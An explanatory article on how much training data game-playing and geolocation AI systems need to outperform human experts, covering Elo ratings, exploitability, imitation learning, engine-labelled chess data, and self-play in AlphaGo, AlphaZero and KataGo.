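# How much data AI systems need to outperform human experts, from board games to geolocation

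## What counts as superhuman, and how data is counted

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is superhuman at a task if it reliably outperforms the best human experts under stated conditions. Developers have claimed this for programs that play chess, Go and Stratego (a board game in which players cannot see the ranks of each other's pieces), and for programs that work out where a photograph was taken. Most of these programs learned from data instead of following hand-written rules. Some had records of games between people, some had photographs with known coordinates, and some had only the games they played against themselves. The amounts of data differ by many orders of magnitude. Comparing them requires a standard of performance and a unit of data, and researchers use several of each.

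### Four levels of performance

The weakest claim is that a program does better than the average person, and much depends on who is included in the average. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed a scale for grading progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks). Above the lowest grades, they compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a program's English prose is compared with that of fluent writers. Without that rule, the claim would mean little for specialist tasks, because a program that can do little more than make legal moves in Go would beat an adult who has never learned the rules.

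Morris and colleagues set expert level at the 90th percentile of skilled adults. Their "exceptional" grade begins at the 99th percentile, and they reserve "superhuman" for a system that outperforms all humans. People within the top few percentiles can differ greatly in strength, as chess ratings show.

The Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised, is a scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

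expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give 0.5. For a lead of 200 points the exponent is −0.5, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and the expected score is 1/1.316, or about 76%. That could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games, or 52 wins and 48 draws. A lead of 400 points gives about 91%. In July 2015 Magnus Carlsen, then the highest-rated player in the world, stood at 2853, while a player with the title of FIDE Master (from the international chess federation, FIDE) typically has a rating in the 2300s. Against someone rated 2300 the formula gives Carlsen about 96%. A program of exactly that expert's strength would take some four points from him in a hundred games.

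Elo ratings are comparable only within the pool of players whose games produced them. If a program has played only other programs, its rating can't be compared with a human's until some games connect the two pools. A 100-point gain also doesn't mean quite the same thing in every game. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the paper that introduced the game-playing program AlphaZero, Silver, Hubert and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the scale in top-level chess compared with Go or shogi (Japanese chess).

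The third level, being better than the best person, is what "superhuman" means in the strict sense. "Reliably" excludes a single lucky win, so the claim needs enough games for a statistical test. The stated conditions include the thinking time, the hardware, the exact rules and whether the human could study the program beforehand. The task matters as well. Morris and colleagues call a system narrow if it handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) objected that breadth is a matter of degree and proposed five levels of it, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) requires a system with superhuman general intelligence to exceed large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, a much higher bar than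 it sets for superhuman skill in a few narrow domains. In a two-player game, the natural comparison is with one person. Elsewhere, anyone claiming superhuman performance has to specify whether the program outdid a single expert or a team.

A program can beat everyone it meets and still have a weakness that nobody has looked for. A program at the fourth level cannot lose, on average, even to an opponent who searches for its weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual measure, exploitability, which is how much the best possible counter-strategy gains over the minimax value of the game. The minimax value is the result a side can secure when both play perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors it is 0 if a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.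 An opponent who always answers with paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the player's exploitability is 0.25.

The same player makes an average profit of 0.25 against anybody who always chooses scissors. Choosing each option a third of the time removes both the weakness and the profit. When both sides play that way, neither can gain by changing, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. A player who cannot lose on average may win less from weak opponents than a player with an exploitable habit, so the fourth level is more than the third with a wider margin.

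Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly in large games. Go, for example, has about 10^172 possible states, too many to work out perfect play. Researchers can instead train an adversary against a particular program. The adversary's winnings give a lower bound on the program's exploitability, so even if it wins nothing, a better adversary might win. The adversary doesn't have to be a good player in general, because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Elo ratings can't represent such a cycle because they give each player a single number. It is also unclear whether "outperforms 100% of humans" includes humans who have learned the program's weakness.

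### How programs learn a task

The learning programs discussed here use neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function that uses many adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input such as a board position into an output such as a move.

In supervised learning, each training example comes with the correct answer, its label. The training procedure compares the network's output with the label, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with more examples. The label may be the camera's coordinates for a photograph, or the move a strong human played for a board position. A board position may also have an engine label, which is an evaluation computed by a stronger program. The examples usually exist before training starts, so their number is easy to state, at least in principle.

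Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of correct answers. The learner, or agent, acts in an environment such as a game or a simulator and receives a reward, for instance 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The agent's own behaviour generates the data, so the data change as the agent improves. The reward may come long after the decision that led to it, and the number of steps in between is called the horizon. In Go, the agent receives a single result after some 200 moves, with no indication of which moves were responsible.

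Game-playing programs often learn a policy network, which gives a probability to each possible move in a position, and a value network, which predicts the outcome from that position. AlphaZero combines them in one network, which Silver and colleagues write as (p, v) = f(s). The network takes the position s and computes the move probabilities p and an expected result v between −1 (certain loss) and 1 (certain win).

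Search means looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, describes the classical design for chess programs as a search function, which looks ahead, combined with an evaluation function, which scores each position. The classical search method, minimax, looks as far ahead as it can and assumes that each side picks its best move. Monte Carlo tree search, which came into use for Go in 2006, samples only some continuations.

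In AlphaZero's version of tree search, each simulation starts at the current position and moves down through possible replies. It favours moves with a high probability under the policy, good average values so far and few visits from earlier simulations. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, the program scores that position with the network's value output and updates the averages along the path. After a fixed number of simulations, the program chooses a move according to how often the simulations visited each one. More simulations generally make the same network play better, so anyone claiming superhuman play has to state the amount of search, among other conditions.

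Self-play is training on games that a system plays against itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as interaction with copies or past versions of oneself. In AlphaZero's form, search picks the moves for both sides until the game ends with a result z. Every position in the game then supplies two targets: the result z, and the probabilities π that the search assigned to the moves. Training reduces the loss

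l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the result. If the network expected 0.6 and the side to move won, this term is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. The second term, a sum over the possible moves, is large when the policy gives little probability to moves that the search preferred. If the search put all its weight on one move, the term is about 1.61 when the policy gives that move a probability of 0.2, and about 0.69 when the policy gives it 0.5. The third term discourages very large parameters θ. Formally, this is close to supervised learning, except that the program computes its own labels, which improve as the network behind the search improves. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, an agent that trains only against its current version can overfit and become good against that one opponent but less good against others.

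Pretraining first trains a network on broad data, such as text or captioned images from the web. Finetuning, which is usually much shorter, then adapts the network to a task using examples of that task.

### Counting one game of Go

Suppose a program plays a 200-move game of Go against itself and runs 1,600 simulations before each move. The table gives five valid ways to count the data this produced.

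| What one counts | Number | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 1 | |
| Results | 1 | one win or loss |
| Positions | 200 | one for each move |
| Positions with symmetries | 1,600 | 200 × 8 rotations and reflections |
| Simulated continuations | 320,000 | 200 × 1,600 simulations |

The 200 positions from one game give the value network fewer than 200 independent examples, because they all share one result. The policy network gets more from them, since the search gives each position its own target. The eightfold increase comes from rotating and reflecting the board, which leaves the rules of Go unchanged and requires no further play. Chess doesn't allow this, as Silver and colleagues point out, because pawns move only forward and castling differs between the two sides of the board. The 320,000 continuations are computation used to choose moves and make better targets. Counting them as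 experience would make the program look like a much slower learner than counting games would.

Reinforcement learning has no natural unit of data. *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning*, the working document behind the research organisation Epoch AI's dataset counts, considers whole episodes (a game, for example), trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions) and the information gained at each step, meaning how far a piece of data can move the current policy towards the best one. Information gain is arguably the measure one would want, since some episodes are much more informative than others, but published papers rarely include enough detail to calculate it. The document therefore uses timesteps, which nearly every paper reports. Programs that play video games often receive four consecutive frames as one input, but the document counts each frame separately. An environment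 step, which is one action in the game, also differs from a training step, which is one adjustment of the parameters. Silver and colleagues used a batch of 4,096 positions for each training step.

Image data is counted in images, and text data is usually counted in words or tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word). Because the units differ, the counts in Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), a chart that draws on Epoch's records, can be compared directly only within one domain, and not, for example, between photographs and game moves.

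### Unique samples, generated data and pretraining

Training often goes through the same data several times. Our World in Data counts a hundred photographs of birds as a hundred data points, however often the learner sees them. Computation also depends on the repetitions, so Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which describes the methods behind Epoch's database, calculates it by multiplying the number of examples by the number of passes. Ten passes over the 200 positions of the Go game would make 2,000 presentations of 200 unique samples. In reinforcement learning, a replay buffer similarly stores past experience so that the agent can learn from each piece more than once, while some other methods discard a sample after a single update.

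Data also differs by source. People have to record human games, medical images and photographs of streets, and often label them too. A computer that knows the rules can generate self-play games, so producing them mainly takes computation. *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning* similarly excludes rotated or resized copies of images from the count because they take little extra effort to acquire. Mixed cases are common. People can supply game positions and an engine the labels, or a simulator can generate experience that human volunteers judge. Ten million samples may therefore take years to collect or an afternoon to compute, depending on their source.

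Pretraining makes the ambiguity worse. By the same document's count, the text collections behind OpenAI's language model GPT-3 held 499 billion tokens, or about 374 billion words. If a developer finetuned such a model on 1,000 labelled examples of a new task, the amount of data could be counted as 1,000 or several hundred billion. The smaller number is what the developer had to gather for the task, and the larger one is closer to everything the system had learned from. When Epoch AI counts computation, it includes the pretrained base model in the total and records finetuning separately. A comparison between a pretrained system and one that started from random parameters needs both numbers for the pretrained system, or the task data will appear to account for skill that came from pretraining.

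Sample efficiency is how much skill a learner gains per sample. It depends on all of these choices, because "sample" in the literature can mean a frame, a trajectory or an episode. It also differs from computational efficiency. For example, two Go programs might reach the same Elo rating with games of 200 moves, the first after a million games with 100 simulations a move and the second after 100,000 games with 1,600 simulations a move. Counted in games, the second is ten times as sample-efficient, but it ran 32 billion simulations to the first program's 20 billion. The first program may be the better choice when games require only computing time, but the second approach is much better when every sample requires a patient, a crash or an hour of an expert's time.

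Published counts also contain errors. Epoch AI labels a database entry "confident" if the true value is probably within a factor of 3, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of about 31. A twofold difference between two estimated dataset sizes is therefore weak evidence that one system needed more data than the other, but a thousandfold difference in the same unit would remain even if the estimates were fairly poor.

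## Learning from recorded games and from an engine's labels

The most direct way to turn recorded games into a playing program is to train a policy network to predict what an expert would do. Researchers call this imitation learning, or behavioural cloning. The label for each recorded position is the move that the expert played there, and training reduces the cross-entropy loss

loss = −log p(expert's move)

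averaged over all the recorded positions. It has the same form as the second term of AlphaZero's loss, with a human's move in place of the search's preferences.

Experts often choose different moves in the same position. Suppose a position occurs many times in the records, and players choose move A in 60% of cases, B in 30% and C in 10%. A network that outputs exactly these frequencies has an average loss of about 0.90. If it gave 98% to A and 1% to each of the others, the loss would rise to about 1.85, because it would be penalised heavily whenever a player chose B or C. Training therefore pushes the network towards the frequencies of human moves, which may not favour the best move.

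A network can learn a great deal this way, including standard openings and which replies are worth considering. But the label doesn't indicate whether the move was any good. A mistake that experts often make counts as a correct answer, and a winning move that nobody plays gets almost no probability. The loss also treats all disagreements with the recorded move alike, whether the network chose an equally good move or overlooked a capture that may decide the game. The records also mostly contain positions that arise between competent players, so after a few errors of its own, the network may be in a position unlike any of its examples.

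### AlphaGo's human games

AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, was the first program to beat a professional Go player on the full-sized board without a handicap. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how the team first trained a 13-layer policy network to imitate human moves, using about 30 million positions from some 160,000 games on the KGS Go Server, an online playing site. Training took 340 million updates with 16 positions each, or about 5.4 billion presentations, which is nearly 190 passes over the data. By one rough estimate, a professional with ten years of study knows between 10,000 and 100,000 games. The number of different games AlphaGo learned from was therefore not far outside the human range, but it went over them many more times than a professional would.

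The network predicted the expert's move in 57.0% of positions held back from training, compared with 44.4% for the best result from other research groups. That score is better than it sounds, because experts disagree with each other. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, had reached 55% with an earlier network and reported that this matched the accuracy of a 6-dan human player. Without any search, that network beat the traditional program GnuGo in 97% of games. Barratt (2019), in *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported that a network surpassed intermediate amateurs after supervised learning on a smaller collection of 53,000 professional games.

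None of these networks was near professional strength. Without search, AlphaGo's networks roughly matched the best Go programs of the time, which played like strong amateurs. AlphaGo needed three further stages to reach professional strength.

In the first of them, the imitation network improved through reinforcement learning in games against earlier versions of itself. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the original imitation network, a lead of at least 240 Elo points. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program ranked 2 dan amateur that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network trained only by supervised learning had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

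The next stage, the value network, showed that 30 million positions can contain little information when they come from so few games. Silver and colleagues first trained it to predict the winner from positions in the human games, which supplied only about 160,000 results. Because neighbouring positions differ by a single stone and share a result, the network memorised the results, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million games of self-play and took one position from each, which kept the number of positions about the same but gave each its own result. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

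Search was the last addition. Running on a single machine, the complete program won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, and a version that ran on many machines beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. The human games were still useful at this stage, since the imitation network worked better inside the search than the stronger network from reinforcement learning. This is presumably because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on one. But AlphaGo is weak evidence for what human records can achieve alone, because its later stages used some 31 million self-play games, about 200 for every human game.

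### Outplaying the teachers

A program that imitates people can outperform them, depending on how it uses its network's probabilities.

Suppose a position has one good move and six bad ones. Each player finds the good move 40% of the time and otherwise picks a bad move at random, so each bad move occurs in 10% of games. A perfect imitator learns these frequencies. If it picks moves at random according to these frequencies, it finds the good move 40% of the time, as the players do. If it always plays the most probable move, it finds the good move every time, because the players' errors were independent and spread over six moves, which made each bad move less common than the good one.

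But if all the players who go wrong choose the same tempting move, that move has 60% of the probability, and the program that always plays the most probable move is wrong every time. It does worse than any of the players it learned from, and training it on more games of the same kind would only reinforce the error.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues made this argument precise in *Transcendence* (2024). They say a model achieves "transcendence" when its average reward exceeds that of the best expert in its training data. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours probable moves. At temperature 1 it draws moves with the learned probabilities, and near 0 it almost always plays the most probable one. In their idealised setting, every expert faces the same positions and the model learns the combined frequencies of their moves perfectly. At temperature 1, the model's average reward is then the average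 of the experts' rewards, which cannot exceed the best expert's. A low temperature amounts to a majority vote among the experts, which can outperform the best of them. A low temperature can also let a model outperform a single expert who usually plays correctly but sometimes moves at random.

The researchers tested the idea on about a billion human games from Lichess, a free online chess server, played between January and October 2023. The models were transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, with 50 million parameters. Each model trained only on games by players below a rating limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. It received the moves as text, without a board or the rules. They then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a strong open-source chess engine.

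At a temperature of 0.001, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The model with a limit of 1500 did not exceed 1500. For the model with a limit of 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 raised Stockfish's estimate of its chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. Much of this increase came from large gains in a few positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly removes occasional blunders.

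Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes extra random errors, but random errors alone don't explain the difference between a 1500 player and a 2000 player. They found that players' choices in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. This fits the theory, but the explanation came after the fact and rests on three models, and the measure leaves out most of the middlegame, where nearly every position is unique. All three models also played at an ordinary amateur level, so the experiment doesn't establish that a vote among the world's best players would beat the best of them. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence of solutions beyond a human expert's reach.

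In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated how strong the effect can be when errors are independent. They created artificial experts who wrote sentences about fictional people and places. Each expert had 20% of the facts right and random errors for the rest. A small language model finetuned on the writing of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

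Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real people often share misconceptions. A model can still outdo each of its sources if people write mostly about what they know, because correct answers then dominate each topic. This helps less in board games, where players can choose openings they know well but must then move in whatever position arises.

People in online discussions of AI disagree about whether imitation could have produced superhuman Go if there had been many more human games from before AlphaGo. Sceptics argue that a network trained to predict human moves gets no signal to improve on them. They say it might become slightly better than the best player, but repeating the old games would never bring it to AlphaZero's level. Others consider the shortage of games a historical accident. They argue that with far more unique games of the same standard, a network would learn everything that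 any of the players knew, and would then need only a little tuning to use all this knowledge at once.

The two sides have partly different targets in mind, since a program can be superhuman without approaching AlphaZero. If the tuning rewards wins, the program is also no longer learning by imitation alone. The remaining question is whether the best players' errors are independent or shared, and there is some reason to think many are shared. Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, said after losing to a later version of AlphaGo that humans had spent thousands of years improving their tactics, only for computers to show that they were completely wrong. A vote among players can't correct a mistake they all make. The sceptics seem to have the better case about play far above the human level, but a narrow margin over the best human remains possible. Nobody can run the experiment, because the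 extra games don't exist and today's players have learned from programs.

### Labels from a chess engine

Chess offers another way to surpass human players, which is to train on positions from human games but use an engine's labels instead of the players' moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took about 530 million different positions from 10 million Lichess games played in February 2023 and labelled them with Stockfish 16.

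Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move. The researchers call this number an action-value. Engines usually give their scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, which the researchers converted with a standard formula:

win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

A one-pawn advantage corresponds to a win probability of about 59%, and a three-pawn advantage to about 75%. The ChessBench dataset has a value for each legal move, about 29 per position, for a total of 15.3 billion action-values.

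The team trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict these values, going through the full collection 2.67 times. The network assigns a probability to each of 128 equal intervals between 0% and 100% rather than outputting a single number. The program then computes the expected value of each legal move and plays the highest, without examining the opponent's replies. The engine looked ahead before training, and the network approximates its results, which researchers call distillation.

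The largest model reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in blitz (fast chess) after 174 games against people, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. This is a strong expert result, but a rating from fast online games doesn't establish that the model reliably beats the best humans. Against other programs on Lichess, its rating was only 2299. The researchers suggest that the gap may exist because people resign lost positions while programs play on, because the two groups seldom meet and so their ratings may not match, and because the model's occasional tactical blunders do more damage against programs. The model received only the current position, so it sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. To help it finish, the researchers used Stockfish to check positions where the model's five best moves all scored above 99%. If Stockfish confirmed those scores, it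 chose among the five moves.

The researchers also varied one part of the training at a time. For the comparison of labels below, they trained a model with 9 million parameters on the same million games each time. "State-value" means one evaluation of the whole position, and "best move" means imitating Stockfish's top choice. The engine times are calculated from the limit of 50 milliseconds per evaluation.

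| Label | Number of labels | Engine time | Puzzles solved | Relative Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-value | 1.6 billion | 930 days | 83.3% | +492 |
| State-value | 55 million | 32 days | 77.5% | +257 |
| Best move | 55 million | 930 days | 65.7% | 0 |

Training on action-values produced a stronger model than training on state-values because there were more action-values to train on. When Ruoss and colleagues gave all three models 40 million labels, the action-value and state-value models performed equally well, and both were about 250 Elo points stronger than the model trained on best moves. A best-move label doesn't show how close the other moves came. Stockfish has to evaluate every legal move to find the best one, and training on only that move discards nearly all of that work. A human expert's label gives similarly little information, and it may also be wrong.

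More games helped at every model size. With 10,000 games, models of 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, doing well on the training positions at the expense of new ones. With 100,000 games, the overfitting disappeared, and a million games gave better results again. Variety also mattered. The standard procedure removed duplicate positions, and when common positions were instead left to appear as often as they do in real games, the share of puzzles solved fell from 83.3% to 49.9%. Giving Stockfish more time made almost no difference. With ten times as long for each label, the small model solved 83.3% of the puzzles instead of 84.0%. For a model of that size, it is better to use Stockfish's time to label more positions than to analyse each one for longer.

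Larger models were stronger, but with diminishing gains. In a tournament among programs, the models with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters reached Elo ratings of 2025, 2259 and 2299. The engine that labeled their training data, playing as it had when it made the labels, reached 2711. The Elo formula predicts that the largest model would score about 9 points in 100 games against it. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether still larger models would close the gap. Factors other than size and data also matter, since Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned through self-play, reached 2418 in the same tournament using its value network without search.

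Counting only the 10 million games understates what strong chess without search required. The games were free to download, but the labels took 8,864 days of engine time, or about 24 years on a single processor. The engine did this work once so that the network wouldn't have to do it in every game. Developing Stockfish also took earlier work. Stockfish 16 uses a neural network that learned from the evaluations of an earlier Stockfish, and that version relied on chess rules of thumb from human experts.

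Ruoss and colleagues point out that training on engine labels depends on a strong program to label the data and is unlikely to produce a network much better than that program. The method can transfer superhuman skill to a new network or make that skill quicker to use, but someone must first obtain the skill another way.

### Unusual positions and other rules

Memorisation can't explain these results, since most positions in a new game are absent from the training data. But new positions from ordinary games still resemble those in the data, and performance drops on positions that don't. In Chess960, the back-row pieces start in a random order. Against other programs, Ruoss and colleagues' smallest model had a Lichess rating of 2054 in normal chess but only 1539 in Chess960.

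Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, distinguished knowing the rules of chess from playing well. They trained a 270-million-parameter model on ChessBench's best-move labels, excluding every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start, such as three queens, or two bishops on the same colour of square. They did not restrict the model to legal moves.

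The model's moves were all legal in ordinary positions, and about 97% were legal in the excluded kinds of position, with a similar figure for Chess960 starting positions. Even on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90% were legal. The quality of its moves fell more. They matched Stockfish's top move in 56% of ordinary test positions, about 30% of those with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops, and 2% of those with the many added knights. These percentages are hard to compare directly, because some positions have many good moves and others only one. In puzzles, where one move is usually much better than the rest, unfamiliar piece combinations lowered the match with Stockfish only from 70.5% to 67.7%.

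Complete games are a clearer test. Mészáros and colleagues entered the model in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, and it came third of six in normal chess and fifth in Chess960. But on Lichess its rating was about the same in both games, 1550 and 1571. The researchers suggest that human opponents also rely on familiar patterns, so the random starting position hurts them too, while Stockfish searches as usual. These ratings aren't comparable with Ruoss and colleagues' 2895, because the normal games were bullet (faster than blitz) and the model had learned from the weakest kind of label.

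Horde changes the game much more, giving White 36 pawns and no king. Black wins by capturing all the pawns. The model still made legal moves 96% of the time, but it finished last against versions of Fairy-Stockfish, an engine for chess variants, winning 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. From about 525 million labelled positions, it had learned how the pieces move well enough to play a game it had never trained on, but most of its skill applied only to ordinary chess.

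## Self-play in Go, chess and shogi

Ruoss and colleagues could train a strong chess network that plays without search because an existing engine, Stockfish, labelled the training positions. In self-play, a program gets its labels from its own games, so it needs neither records of human games nor a stronger engine.

The best-known early example is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s. Its neural network estimated the chance of winning from a position, and the program chose the move that led to the best estimate. After each move, training shifted the previous estimate towards the new one, a method called temporal-difference learning. If the network put the chance of winning at 55% in one position and 60% in the next, the first estimate rose a little. Only the end of a game supplied a real result, but over many games these results also changed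 the estimates for earlier positions. After about 1.5 million games, TD-Gammon played nearly as well as the best people. The dice probably helped, because they exposed the program to a wide variety of positions.

Chess was harder. Reviewing earlier work, Silver and colleagues report that NeuroChess, which learned by the same method, won only 13% of its games against the engine GnuChess. A later program, Meep, trained by self-play and won 13 of 15 games against international masters, who rank just below grandmasters. But Meep evaluated positions with human-designed features, and engines with hand-written evaluations remained stronger than those with neural networks.

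### One turn of the AlphaZero loop

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go without the human games that AlphaGo had started from, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. Both began with random parameters, then repeatedly played against themselves and trained on those games.

In each position, the network first proposes moves, and these proposals can be wrong even after long training. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a position in which White could give checkmate in one move. The network of Leela Chess Zero, which follows AlphaZero's method, gave a probability of 28.8% to the checkmate, 35.8% to a pawn capture and 26.1% to another queen move.

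Tree search then examines the proposals. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes the search in his program KataGo, which closely resembles AlphaZero's. At each position in the tree, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of

V + 1.1 × P × √N / (1 + n)

where V is the average value found after that move so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of simulations that have already tried it, and N is the number that have tried any move from that position. The second term favours moves that the network likes, but it shrinks as the simulations accumulate, and V then decides.

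In the chess position, the first simulation to try the checkmate would reach the end of the game, where the rules set the value at exactly 1, the maximum. If the other moves averaged 0.6, the formula would assign about 750 of 800 simulations to the checkmate. The move's search probability, which is its share of the simulations, would be about 94%, compared with the network's initial estimate of 28.8%.

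The program draws its move according to the search probabilities and plays on in the same way until the game ends. Training then reduces the loss given earlier,

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Reducing this loss brings the predicted result v closer to the actual result z (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and the network's move probabilities p closer to the search probabilities π. The constant c sets how strongly training discourages large parameters θ. The next games use the updated network, so the search starts from better move probabilities and can improve on them again.

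The search probabilities are usually better than the network's own because the search looks at positions later in the game, where the outcome is often clearer. The search also averages many evaluations, and Silver and colleagues argue that this tends to cancel the network's errors, whereas minimax passes the largest errors up to the current position. Without the results of finished games, which are determined by the rules, a search guided by bad evaluations could keep confirming them.

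This only works with enough search, because with too few simulations π hardly differs from p and the policy has little to learn from it. The search may also never try a good move if the network gives that move almost no probability. The programs therefore mix random noise into the probabilities at the current position. In KataGo, the noise makes up a quarter of the total.

AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight rotations and reflections of each Go position. It generated games only with its best network so far, which a new network could replace by winning 55% of the games in a test match. AlphaZero used no symmetries and always generated games with its latest parameters. In their 2018 journal paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaZero still won 61% of its games against the three-day version of AlphaGo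 Zero.

### Games needed to pass people, and games in the whole run

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, Quanta Magazine (2017) reported. It then won 100 games to 0 against AlphaGo Lee, the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the many-time world champion Lee Sedol. A second run with a larger network lasted 40 days and 29 million games. Google DeepMind (2017) said that this version outperformed AlphaGo Master, which had beaten Ke Jie.

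The table combines these runs with the three in the AlphaZero preprint. Its last column is an estimate that assumes each program generated games at a constant rate during training.

| Run | Games in whole run | Training steps | Reference opponent | When it passed | Estimated games by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 4.9 million | 700,000 | AlphaGo Lee | within 3 days | at most 4.9 million |
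| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 29 million | 3.1 million | AlphaGo Master | 21 days | 15 million |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 700,000 | Stockfish | 4 of 9 hours | 19 million |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 700,000 | Elmo | under 2 of 12 hours | 4 million |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 700,000 | AlphaGo Lee | 8 of 34 hours | 5 million |

Surpassing AlphaGo Lee is a reasonable proxy for surpassing the best human Go players, since Lee Sedol won only one of his five games against it. AlphaZero surpassed AlphaGo Lee about a quarter of the way through its training run and kept improving after that.

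AlphaZero needed 19 million games of chess to surpass Stockfish, which was already far stronger than any person, so it must have passed the best human players well before then. The shogi figure is lower because Elmo was a weaker reference, not because shogi is easier to learn. Shogi programs had only recently begun to beat human champions, while chess programs had been improving for two decades since Deep Blue defeated the world champion in 1997. Shogi also has more possible states than chess, which Plaat puts at about 10^71 and 10^47 respectively.

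Each program had one second per move in these comparisons during training, and the longer matches came afterwards. In the first match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72, but Stockfish's developers objected to the fixed minute per move and their program's small amount of memory. In the journal paper, both sides had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, a score of 57%, or a lead of only about 50 Elo points. It won 91% of its games against Elmo.

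AlphaZero trained on 4,096 positions per step, or about 2.9 billion over 700,000 steps, counting repeats. At 200 moves per game, its 21 million Go games contained about 4.2 billion positions. It therefore trained on each position less than once on average, whereas AlphaGo's imitation network trained on each position from its human games nearly 190 times. Reusing old games is less necessary when a program can generate as many new ones as needed.

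The number of training steps can be misleading too. For the journal paper, Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero on Go again for the same 700,000 steps, but over 13 days instead of 34 hours. This time it passed AlphaGo Lee after 74,000 steps instead of 165,000, but took 30 hours instead of 8. The chips that generated games had about nine times as long for each training step, so the program probably learned from more new games at each step. It probably also needed more games in total to pass AlphaGo Lee, despite taking fewer steps.

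Training time depends even more on the hardware. AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, so four hours of self-play used 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on one chip.

### How KataGo reduced the cost

Facebook's ELF OpenGo, a replication of AlphaZero for Go, generated its games on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for about two weeks. Wu's KataGo surpassed it after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same type. KataGo used 1.4 GPU-years, compared with 74 for ELF OpenGo, roughly a fiftyfold reduction. When both programs ran 1,600 simulations per move, KataGo won 239 of 400 games, a lead of about 69 Elo points. KataGo started from random play and used no human games.

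Wu also recorded how KataGo improved. He rated its networks in games against other programs, with ELF at about 0 on the scale.

| Training time | Games so far | Recorded positions | Elo | Wu's rough description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 days | 0.4 million | 23 million | −1276 | strong or top amateur |
| 1.75 days | 1.0 million | 55 million | −850 | strong professional |
| 7.5 days | 2.5 million | 140 million | −329 | superhuman |
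| 19 days | 4.2 million | 241 million | +76 | superhuman |

By this account, KataGo surpassed the best human players after between 1 million and 2.5 million self-play games. The descriptions are estimates, not results of matches against people, and they assume 1,600 simulations per move. About half the games were played on smaller-than-standard boards. Even so, a million games is at least ten times as many as a professional is likely to know.

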